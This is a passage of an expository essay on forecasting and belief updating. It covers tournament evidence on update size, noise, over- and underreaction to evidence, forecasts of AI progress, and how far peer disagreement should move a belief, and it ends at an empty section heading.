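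Suppose that training improves only first forecasts. An untrained forecaster starts at 40% on whether a government will fall. A trained one looks up how often such governments fall and starts at 20%. Both later settle on 10%. The trained forecaster has the better record and the smaller update (10 points instead of 30), but her advantage came entirely from her starting point. Mediation analysis would still attribute part of the improvement to her smaller step. We could rule out this error only by assuming that training changed nothing else that affects both step size and accuracy, but a course on base rates very likely changed first forecasts, which affect both.

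The trained and untrained groups may also not have been strictly comparable. The sample included only people who had updated on at least ten questions, and training may have affected who reached that number, for example by persuading some less committed volunteers to keep updating.

Atanasov and colleagues think base rates could be part of the explanation. A forecaster who relies on a stable historical frequency will give less weight to each new detail. They compare this to two versions of FiveThirtyEight's 2016 US presidential forecast. One version moved less than the polls-only version because it added steadier information, such as economic indicators. They also suggest that training could have helped people average several sources instead of relying on one. A third idea, that trained people read more widely and noticed weaker signals, fits the data badly because forecasters who took small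 steps didn't follow the news more closely than others.

The researchers warn against telling people to make small updates. Accurate forecasters had good reason to trust their earlier forecasts, but a less accurate forecaster who copied their small steps would place too much trust in weaker forecasts.

### Noise as a common cause

Small steps and accuracy might also go together because both result from steadier judgment. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this in *Bias, Information, Noise*, which uses the same tournament to examine why some groups forecast better than others. Their model divides forecasting performance into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that follows the actual outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

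They illustrate the difference with two coin tosses, where the event is again two heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss moves from 25% to 50% after heads and to 0% after tails. A second forecaster sees the result of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. She makes the same moves, and her forecasts still average the correct 25%, so she isn't biased, but they are unrelated to what happens. Because both forecasters take steps of the same size, we can tell which one learned something only by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

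Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and focused on people's forecasts 30 days before the answer was known. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They compared untrained people with trained people, individuals with teams, and ordinary teams with superforecasters. In every comparison, lower noise was the main reason for the improvement in accuracy.

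This was true even of training, which was partly meant to correct biases. Training barely changed the bias toward predicting change, which was 0.46 on the model's scale for untrained individuals and 0.45 for trained ones. In the model, change occurred on roughly 19% of the questions, and someone with a bias of 0.46 and no other information would put the chance of change at about 33%. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the research, training reduced noise slightly and teamwork reduced it a lot, no matter how far ahead people were forecasting.

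In Augenblick and Rabin's analysis, random errors in a person's stated probabilities always add to her movement. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 points add an average of 0.02 per update, so ten updates would add almost as much movement as the whole benchmark for someone who starts at 30%. To explain all the excess movement in the tournament, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when a forecast was near 50%. Augenblick and Rabin consider this too large for slips in reporting, but it seems less implausible if people's actual judgments varied from day to day.

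If training steadied those judgments, it would have made forecasts more accurate and updates smaller. This is a reasonable inference, but the noise study doesn't test it directly, because it compares many people's forecasts at the same point before each outcome. Update magnitude is how much one person's forecast changes over time. Someone who misreads a question in January and keeps the same forecast until June adds noise to the group without making any large updates.

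The distinction between information and noise also helps explain why shrinking everyone's updates made the last forecasts worse. An update usually contains both, so cutting every update by 30% removes 30% of the noise but also 30% of the response to real news. Better methods reduce the noise while keeping the information. Slides from the business school INSEAD (2023) recommend training, pooling the judgments of several people, and "noise audits", which check how much judgments of the same case vary. Pooling works because people's random errors partly cancel out while the information they share remains.

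### Effort and approaching deadlines

The tournament's daily scoring favored people who kept returning to the site. Suppose two people start at 40% on a question that is open for 100 days, and both conclude from a report on day 20 that the chance is only 10%. One enters the new figure immediately, while the other doesn't log in to enter it until day 60. If the event never happens, their average daily Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.20 (lower is better), even though they made the same judgments.

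Frequent updating may reflect effort rather than better judgment. This is a serious objection, especially since participants were volunteers who chose how hard to work. In a workplace that paid everyone to check the news daily, frequent updaters might have a much smaller advantage. However, Atanasov and colleagues point out that effort did not always go with accuracy, since people who attempted more questions were no more accurate on average. Effort is also a poor explanation for the link between accuracy and small steps, because people who took small steps logged in less often.

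Deadlines are a bigger problem for the finding about small steps. Suppose a forecaster starts the nine-month version of the Assad question at 25% and assumes the same risk every month. Assad then has a 13% chance of falling in the first half of the period, which would raise her forecast 75 points to 100%, and an 87% chance of surviving it, which should lower her forecast 12 points to 13%. She knows that her next move will probably be downward, but she is still rational because the rare large rise balances the likely small fall.

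If she updates every month and Assad survives throughout, she will make nine downward steps of two to three points each. Her total movement will be only 0.007, compared with a benchmark of 0.1875. She will be adjusting only for the passage of time, but she will look like an exceptionally careful forecaster who makes frequent, small updates, and her score will improve as her forecasts approach zero.

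Lowering the forecast in this way is correct, but it takes much less insight than judging how much a general's defection matters. Atanasov and colleagues note that lowering forecasts mechanically hurts accuracy when the event does happen. Most of the tournament's questions had deadlines and ended with the status quo intact, so part of the link between small steps and accuracy may be due to the kind of question the organisers tended to ask.

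### When small adjustments do harm

In supply-chain planning, by contrast, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that small adjustments often made forecasts worse, while large ones tended to improve them. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from companies where software predicts demand for each product and staff then adjust the figures.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the research, describes how this happened. The four companies, all based in Britain, were a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average they adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food company adjusted 91%. Many of the changes were tiny, as if staff wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings grew tired and adjusted fewer of the forecasts that came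 up later.

Large adjustments were riskier for the person making them, because senior managers might notice if they went wrong. Fildes and Goodwin think staff therefore made them only when they had reliable information the software lacked, such as news of a coming promotion. Even so, more than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, excluding those at the retailer, where staff were often estimating how much stock to hold instead of likely sales. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help, so the researchers blame optimism.

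None of this contradicts the tournament results. Volunteers with good first forecasts often needed to change them only slightly when new evidence arrived, whereas planners who made small changes to sales forecasts often had no new evidence.

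## When do people revise too little, and when too much?

People usually revise too little when evidence is strong and too much when it is weak. Psychologists took decades to find this pattern, partly because two well-known experiments seemed to contradict each other.

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards gave people problems about two bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips make the odds (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The probability that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%. Edwards called this conservatism,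 because their estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough.

In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky seemed to find the opposite. They told participants about a set of short descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that 70 were engineers, and another heard that only 30 were. Participants then read about Dick, a married man of 30 who is able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The description suits a lawyer as well as an engineer, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance that Dick is an engineer should stay at 70% or 30%. Both groups said about 50%. People used the proportions correctly when they had no description, but an uninformative one led them to ignore the proportions, which is an extreme case of base-rate neglect.

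An equation that the economist David Grether used in 1980 shows why the two results are compatible:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b × log of the likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, a and b both equal 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism means that b is below 1. Edwards chose the bag with a coin toss, so the old log-odds were zero and his experiment couldn't reveal base-rate neglect. Dick's description had a log likelihood ratio of zero, so it couldn't reveal conservatism. The same person could easily make both mistakes. We still need to explain why b is below 1 in some situations and above 1 in others.

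### How extreme the evidence looks

Dale Griffin and Tversky offered an explanation in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). A glowing reference from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Griffin and Tversky argued that people focus mainly on strength and adjust too little for weight.

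In one experiment, participants imagined a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, without knowing which side. After three heads in three spins, the odds of a heads bias are 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen spins give the same probability, because heads again lead by three. Yet participants were too confident after three heads out of three and not confident enough after ten out of seventeen. Edwards's sample resembles the longer run of spins. Two-thirds red doesn't look extreme, and people gave too little weight to the number of draws.

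In 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu studied another factor, whether the world is changing. Participants watched balls come from a mostly red urn, knowing that the source might switch at some point to a mostly blue one. If the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%, and the first urn is 60% red and the second 60% blue, then a blue ball on the first draw means there is only a 3% chance that the source has switched. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, the same ball means there is a 69% chance. Massey and Wu found that people overreacted when switches were rare and a ball's color was weak evidence, and underreacted when switches were common and the color was strong evidence. People responded to the ball they had just seen and neglected how likely a switch was and how much the color revealed.

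### Knowing the direction but not the distance

Augenblick and colleagues offer a more general explanation. An employee whose manager praises her knows that her chances of promotion have risen, but only roughly by how much. If she had no idea how much, she would treat all praise as moderately good news, overreacting to a passing compliment and underreacting to a glowing annual review. Most people can partly tell the two apart. But if they know their estimate is rough, they will sensibly pull it toward a middling value, and so make the same errors to a lesser degree.

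Augenblick and colleagues use "strength" for everything a signal is worth, measured by the size of its log likelihood ratio. Call this S. Under some assumptions about how strengths and errors vary, the strength that people perceive is on average

perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if people judge strength precisely and close to 0 if they can hardly tell strong signals from weak ones. The constant k depends partly on how strong they expect signals to be. In the researchers' first experiment, k was 0.88 and β was 0.76. For someone who starts at 50%, those values imply the following updates:

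| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Correct new probability | Probability implied by the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.3% |

The overreactions are small in percentage points, but they would add up if a forecaster made one every day. The underreactions are larger, and even one matters.

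The experiment was a version of Edwards's task, with 500 participants and two decks of cards. The green deck had more of one suit and the purple deck had more of the other. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers used decks of 337 or 1,665 cards to make the arithmetic difficult, and varied the mix of suits so that the likelihood ratio ranged from about 1.02 to 20. Almost everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, but they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they really were and the strongest as having about two-thirds of their actual strength.

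Earlier researchers had missed the overreaction because they hadn't looked for it. In the studies that Augenblick and colleagues reviewed, a single signal of this kind never had a likelihood ratio below 1.5. Each of Edwards's chips had a ratio of 2.3, which is above the point where overreaction turned into underreaction.

The formula doesn't fully account for his result, though. A twelve-chip sample with a likelihood ratio of 30 is slightly stronger evidence than anything in the card experiment, and the formula gives an answer of about 90% for it, not 70% to 80%. The number of draws may explain the remaining gap. Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same overall strength, as Griffin and Tversky would have expected.

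A second card experiment, with another 500 people, used starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50%. The pattern was the same, and base-rate neglect was slight. On average, people gave their starting log-odds 94% to 98% of the proper weight, depending on the method of estimation, whereas people who read the character sketch of Dick had given them almost none. People evidently remember clear instructions about a deck of cards better than a proportion mentioned before a character sketch.

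Augenblick and colleagues then turned to a more familiar subject, asking 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot. For each quarter, the fans first saw the score, the time left and the correct starting probability, which came from a website that calculates win probabilities from past games. They then gave a new estimate after each of four possessions. A basket in the final minutes is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first quarter. The fans knew this but didn't adjust enough for it. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

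The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at a different point in each experiment, at an estimated likelihood ratio of about 1.8 or 2.1 for cards and only about 1.2 for basketball. A forecaster therefore can't correct herself by learning a single threshold for "weak" evidence. The threshold probably depends on what kind of news she is used to.

### Betting and financial markets

The other two tests used market prices, for which nobody knows the correct probabilities, so Augenblick and colleagues compared movement with the fall in uncertainty. The two should be equal on average if a market is rational. News usually becomes more informative as an outcome approaches, so they expected too much movement early and too little late.

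The sports data came from Betfair, a betting exchange, and covered about 260,000 events in soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football. In every sport, prices moved too much early in the game and too little near the end. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came for the fans in the experiment. When the average fall in uncertainty was one unit greater, movement was only 0.81 to 0.95 units greater, depending on the sport, whereas in a rational market it would have been a full unit greater.

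The financial-market data came from options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. Option prices show how likely investors think the index is to finish in a given range on a given date. These probabilities swung back and forth months before that date, when the day's news settled almost nothing about the final value. In roughly the last ten trading days, they moved too little. The corresponding figure here was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk.

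The pattern also holds in markets, where real money is at stake, but market data are weaker evidence about its cause. A price isn't any one person's belief, the researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and base-rate neglect can also create excess movement. The card experiments avoid these problems, but they resemble a maths test.

The explanation also assumes that people notice the evidence and know which way it points, which may not hold outside the laboratory. Someone who can't tell whether a piece of news is good or bad will tend not to revise their beliefs, and someone who doesn't notice a weak signal can't overreact to it. A bare objection to a chatbot's answer is also a weak signal, but it clearly points against the answer.

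The error was smaller among people who had more practice at the task, gave more consistent answers or did better on a short test of careful reasoning. If the same is true of forecasting, skilled forecasters should vary the size of their updates more than others do, making very small changes on most days and large ones on a few. The average update of 11 points among the tournament's superforecasters could be a mix of such small and large changes.

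### When there are more than two possibilities

Most laboratory tasks have only two possible answers, which may be why people so often underreact in them. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, repeated the classic task with two to eleven bags of colored balls. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but most overreacted when there were three, and the overreaction grew with the number of bags.

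Their example is an investor who sees the price of an asset rise. If the asset is either good, with a 70% chance of a rise, or bad, with a 30% chance, and she starts out thinking both equally likely, the rise should increase her probability that it is good from 50% to 70%. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, and all five are equally likely at the start, the same rise should increase that probability only from 20% to 28%, because the neighboring types also fit a rise quite well. Ba and colleagues argue that people can't keep all five types in mind, so they focus on the one that best matches what they saw, here the good asset, and give it too much probability.

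People then process this simplified picture imprecisely, which makes them react less. With two possibilities, this effect is stronger and people underreact, but with more, the narrow focus of attention has the larger effect and they overreact. Surprise also matters, since even with only two bags, people overreacted to a ball that went against a lopsided starting probability and underreacted to one that confirmed it.

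This account also implies more overreaction to weak signals than to strong ones, so the card experiments can't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. Ba and colleagues' version better explains why financial markets, where an investor must consider many outcomes at once, seem to overreact more than people in laboratories.

The weak–strong pattern does not always hold. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, point out that the strength of a signal usually depends on several features. If people neglect one feature, they may become too sensitive to another and overreact to weak and strong signals alike. For example, if a pollster is so unreliable that neither a 2-point nor a 20-point lead in its polls means much, a reader who looks only at the size of the lead will overreact to both. So a forecaster should check whether the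 source is reliable before making a large update on dramatic news.

### When small steps fail

Small updates suit weak evidence, but forecasters revise too little when they treat strong evidence as routine. When researchers rescaled everyone's updates in the tournament, they found a slight underreaction, which is only a hint of this problem. Most of the tournament's questions ended with the status quo unchanged. Forecasts about AI are a harder test because AI has been changing so fast.

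Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

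Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the experts thought every year equally likely, that is about 6% a year. A 6% event can happen even when the forecast was reasonable, but so many misses in the same direction are harder to excuse.

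### Did forecasters start too low or revise too slowly?

Forecasters could miss in this way by starting much too low, even if they then responded to each new result exactly as they should, or by starting at a sensible figure and responding too little. Only the second is a failure of updating, and we can't tell which occurred from a single forecast per person.

Some forecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity started with low probabilities for AI progress. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters put a 2.3% chance on AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI achieved that score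 in July 2025, giving superforecasters a Brier score of 1.91 and experts 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible.

But the participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, as Hadshar records, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. We can't tell from their answers how they would have responded to the next three years of news. They also weren't cautious about technology in general, since they expected far too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

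Better evidence comes from asking the same people twice. The expert panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public, and in summer 2025 it asked them how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. They used a scale on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what happened when the panel repeated the question nine months later:

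| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters started below the experts, moved about twice as far, and closed half the gap. By spring 2026, they had gone past the experts on some other questions. Their median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. So the superforecasters' poor record on AI seems to come more from starting low than from being reluctant to revise. The public is more likely to have revised slowly, since it started lowest and hardly moved, although many people may not have followed the news.

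Both conclusions are uncertain. Nobody will know the right answer to the main question until 2040, so an increase of 0.39 could be too small or too large. People who revise too slowly tend to keep moving in the same direction, because each revision leaves some evidence unused. Two surveys are too few to show that pattern, and even a long run of upward revisions might only mean that AI kept surprising people who were updating correctly.

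A shorter-term question suggests that superforecasters and experts were also somewhat slow. In the same spring survey, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4, which would mean doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The panelists had already seen AI exceed many forecasts, but their new forecasts made little allowance for that happening again.

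Something similar may have happened when the panel considered forecasting itself. In a February 2026 survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. By July, AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on it, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The forecast may still turn out to be right, since matching humans isn't the same as beating them. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, made a much larger revision. In 2025 he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and a year later he thought they were close.

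Forecasters often underestimate AI, but not always. An earlier analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and research output. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. That was almost exactly right, so a good forecast was possible on at least some of the questions that others missed. The same survey was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

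Todd's account of his mistakes suggests what went wrong. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. He also misread early gains on benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but on the curve that scores tend to follow, it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

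Massey and Wu's experiments suggest that forecasters would underreact here, because the system was changing and the signals were clear. Suppose a forecaster gives the faster trend a 10% chance of continuing, and each of the next three quarters brings results that are three times as probable if it does. She should go from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. If she treats each quarter's results as only 1.5 times as probable if the trend continues, she will go to 14%, 20% and 27%. Her updates will be frequent, small and always in the right direction, but after nine months she will still think the trend is unlikely to continue when it probably will.

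## How far should another person's disagreement move a belief?

Another person's disagreement is evidence, and how far it should move a belief depends on how much more often that person objects to wrong answers than to right ones.

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, and a friend tells her she is wrong. She knows from experience that he objects to 60% of her wrong answers about history and 15% of her right ones. His objection is four times as likely if she is wrong, so she should divide her odds of being right by four. That takes them from 9:1 to 2.25:1 and lowers her confidence to 69%.

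Counting cases gives the same result. If she gives 1,000 answers with well-calibrated 90% confidence, 900 will be right and 100 wrong. Her friend will object to 135 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the 195 answers he disputes will be right. Most of his objections are mistaken because she makes few errors for him to catch, but each objection is still a good reason for her to be less sure.

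His silence is evidence too. He stays silent on 85% of her right answers and only 40% of her wrong ones, so her confidence should rise to 95% when he does. Silence changes her confidence much less than an objection does, but it is about four times as common, and the two effects balance. If she lowered her confidence after every objection and never raised it after a silence, she would gradually come to doubt herself for no good reason.

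| How often the critic objects | Confidence before | After an objection | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% if wrong, 15% if right | 90% | 69% | 95% |
| 60% if wrong, 15% if right | 99% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 30% if wrong, 25% if right | 90% | 88% | 91% |

If she starts at 99%, the same objection lowers her confidence by only three points. An onlooker might think she had barely listened, although her odds still fall by a factor of four. The critic in the last row objects almost regardless of whether she is right, so his objection should hardly change her confidence, however certain he sounds. Since people tend to overreact to weak evidence, she may well give him too much weight.

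To judge a critic's record, she also has to count the answers he didn't dispute. Say she looks back over 200 of her answers, of which 160 were right and 40 wrong, and finds that her friend disputed 24 of each. He disputed 60% of her wrong answers and only 15% of her right ones, so he is the same useful critic as before, even though only half of his objections were right.

These figures apply to an objection without reasons. If her friend shows her a page from an encyclopedia, she should judge the page, and his track record hardly matters. A weak argument might even support her belief, if he would probably have found a better one had she been wrong.

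### The same objection, three times

Suppose the friend says "that's wrong" three times. If she treats each objection as fresh evidence and divides her odds by four each time, her confidence goes from 90% to 69%, then 36%, then 12%. She ends up thinking she was probably wrong, even though she has learned only that he hasn't changed his mind since the first objection.

Her mistake is to use the same likelihood ratio each time. Once he has objected, she should ask how much more likely he is to object again if she is wrong than if she is right. If he always sticks to what he has said, he is no more likely to, and she should stay at 69%. If he backs down slightly more often when he is mistaken, repeating 90% of his correct objections and 75% of his incorrect ones, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and should move her only to 65%.

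A repeated objection deserves more weight if the person objecting has done something in the meantime that could have changed his mind. If he disputes a date, looks it up and still objects, he has made a new check, and the listener should take it seriously even before hearing what he found.

Objections from three friends with equally good records could justify a fall to 12%, provided the friends had formed their views separately. If the second friend is only repeating the first, his objection adds nothing. If he copies the first friend half the time and otherwise thinks for himself, then after the first objection he would also object 80% of the time when she is wrong and 57.5% of the time when she is right. His objection should then move her from 69% to 62%, whereas treating him as fully independent would take her to 36%.

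In an August 2026 article listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, the decision researcher Jack Soll and his co-authors report that people seeking advice sometimes reveal their own preliminary conclusions first. If this draws advisers toward the seeker's view, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An objection from an adviser who resisted that pull may be stronger evidence.

### When two equals disagree

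Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, disagreement between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a standard example, two people watch a horse race from equally good seats, and one thinks Horse A won while the other thinks Horse B won.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for what he calls the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. If you instead assumed in every disagreement that your peer had probably made the mistake, you could eventually conclude that she makes most of the mistakes and that you are the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that you could reach this conclusion without anyone checking an answer.

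The arithmetic from the treaty example gives the same result. If two people are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently, each will disagree with 90% of the other's wrong answers and 10% of the other's right ones. Disagreement therefore divides each person's odds of being right by nine, so someone who was 90% sure should become 50% sure. The friend in the treaty example has less effect because he misses 40% of her errors, so he isn't a peer in this sense.

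One worry about the equal weight view is that it would leave us with hardly any opinions, because smart, well-informed friends disagree about almost everything interesting. In *Reflection and disagreement*, Elga denies that the view has this consequence and extends the view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises the stranger problem that some philosophers reject the view itself. A believer who is 90% sure of it and meets a peer who gives it 10% would have to drop to 50%. This is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that the view is false, because a correct rule could still require its followers to doubt it.

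A more serious objection, from Kelly's (2010) *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, is that giving both opinions equal weight ignores how well each person has judged the evidence. Suppose two analysts read the same report, which on a correct reading gives a coup a 30% chance. One says 30% and the other 90%. If they split the difference, both go to 60%, and the analyst who read the report correctly moves away from what it supports. Now suppose both misread it and say 80% and 90%. Splitting the difference would make 85% the reasonable answer, even though nothing in the report supports it. Kelly complains that this lets unreasonable beliefs "bootstrap" themselves into being reasonable.

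Kelly proposes the total evidence view instead, which holds that what you are justified in believing depends on all your evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer reads it differently. The analyst who said 30% may then be entitled to move less than the one who said 90%. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still thinks equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

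Kelly's view is hard to apply because the analyst who misread the report also thinks she read it correctly. The two analysts can't give extra weight to the better reading until they know whose it is. However, they can go back to the report, which is often the best response to a disagreement. If one of them finds the misread sentence, they no longer have any reason to split the difference.

### Being steadfast without refusing to move

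Philosophers call the probability that someone gives to a claim a "credence". A view is steadfast if it allows people to keep their original belief or credence when a peer disagrees. Conciliatory views, including the equal weight view, require them to move at least somewhat toward the peer's position. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) lists Kelly among the defenders of steadfast responses, but his total evidence view still counts a peer's opinion as evidence.

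Easwaran and colleagues describe the positions as different weights in an average. A steadfast person gives her own opinion a weight close to one, while a deferential person gives hers a weight close to zero. The steadfast person can still move a little. If she is at 90%, her peer is at 30%, and she gives her own view 95% of the weight, she moves to 87%.

Someone with strong evidence can also look steadfast when she has followed Bayes' rule exactly. After the fall from 99% to 96%, she would still say that the treaty dates from 1494. The philosopher Weber makes the related point that conciliatory views could require people to give a peer's belief at least some weight without requiring them to change their attitude in every disagreement. Someone who keeps her answer may therefore have been steadfast, or she may have lowered her confidence too little to change what she says.

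According to *More hope for conciliationism*, conciliatory views have received mostly negative attention since the early debate. But the two sides differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Both can accept that the woman in the treaty example should lose some confidence, because her friend is more likely to object when she is wrong. They mainly disagree about whether someone who has judged the evidence correctly may concede less than someone who hasn't. When she can't tell whether she has judged it correctly, her friend's record is a better guide than her feeling of being right.

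### Should two probabilities be averaged or multiplied?

Suppose the friend gives a probability instead of just objecting. She is 90% sure of 1494, and he puts it at 30%. The simplest way to combine their opinions is to average them, which gives 60%. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead, a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If p is her probability and q is his, then

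new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Her odds are 9 to 1 and his are 3 to 7. Their product is 27 to 7, so her new probability is 79%.

Multiplying gives the same result as Bayes' rule if she assumes that her friend's chance of stating a given probability is proportional to that probability when the claim is true, and to one minus that probability when it is false. If he rounds to the nearest 10%, for example, he has a 3 in 55 chance of saying 30% when the claim is true and a 7 in 55 chance when it is false. His "30%" is then evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Multiplying in its simplest form also assumes that they have completely separate evidence and respond to it equally reliably.

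The two rules differ most clearly when the friend says 50%. Averaging takes her from 90% to 70%, while multiplying leaves her at 90%. If he has never heard of the treaty, his 50% reflects only ignorance, and she should stay at 90%. But if he has studied the same sources she has and thinks they support both sides equally, he has given her a reason to doubt her reading of them, and something like 70% seems sensible.

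Averaging also fails when people agree. Easwaran and colleagues quote a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dose and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. The colleague is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though she has just received good confirmation. Christensen thinks her confidence should rise, and that this is compatible with giving her colleague's opinion equal weight. Easwaran and colleagues agree, saying that equal weight only requires treating the two opinions symmetrically, which multiplying does as well as averaging.

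Multiplying the two doctors' odds gives 99.9%, which would be far too high if both had used the same dosage table and it contained a misprint. Shared background information causes a similar problem. Suppose two forecasters each give an event a 10% chance only because such events happen 10% of the time. Multiplying their odds gives 1.2%, because it counts the same base rate twice. Dividing the product by the odds they share restores the 10%. Easwaran and colleagues offer a version of their rule for people with common background knowledge.

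Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on the order in which people talk. Someone at 30% who meets a person at 50% and then one at 80% moves to 40% and then 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 52.5%, and if she meets both at once, at 53.3%. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in every case.

Another of Easwaran and colleagues' objections to averaging seems weaker. One person thinks each of two coins has a one-third chance of landing heads, and another thinks two-thirds, but both are sure the tosses don't affect each other. If they average their probabilities for every pair of results, a head on the first coin raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. Easwaran and colleagues count this as a fault, since both people thought the tosses were independent. But a head is some evidence that the person who expected more heads was right, so the increase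 makes sense for someone unsure whom to believe.

The case for multiplying is strongest when each person has separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a proof by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Suppose you have seen a coin land heads in 7 of 10 tosses, a friend has seen 2 heads in 10 other tosses, and neither of you had any earlier view about the coin. If you multiply your probability for each possible bias of the coin by your friend's, you reach the opinion of someone who saw all 20 tosses and counted 9 heads.

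Easwaran and colleagues present their rule as a shortcut and accept Bayes' rule as the real standard. Following Bayes' rule in full requires deciding in advance how likely every possible adviser is to hold every possible opinion. Even two claims and two advisers who round to the nearest 10% produce more than 300,000 possibilities. Multiplying is the better shortcut when advisers bring new information, and averaging is safer when they have mostly reread the same information.

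### How much weight do people give to advice?

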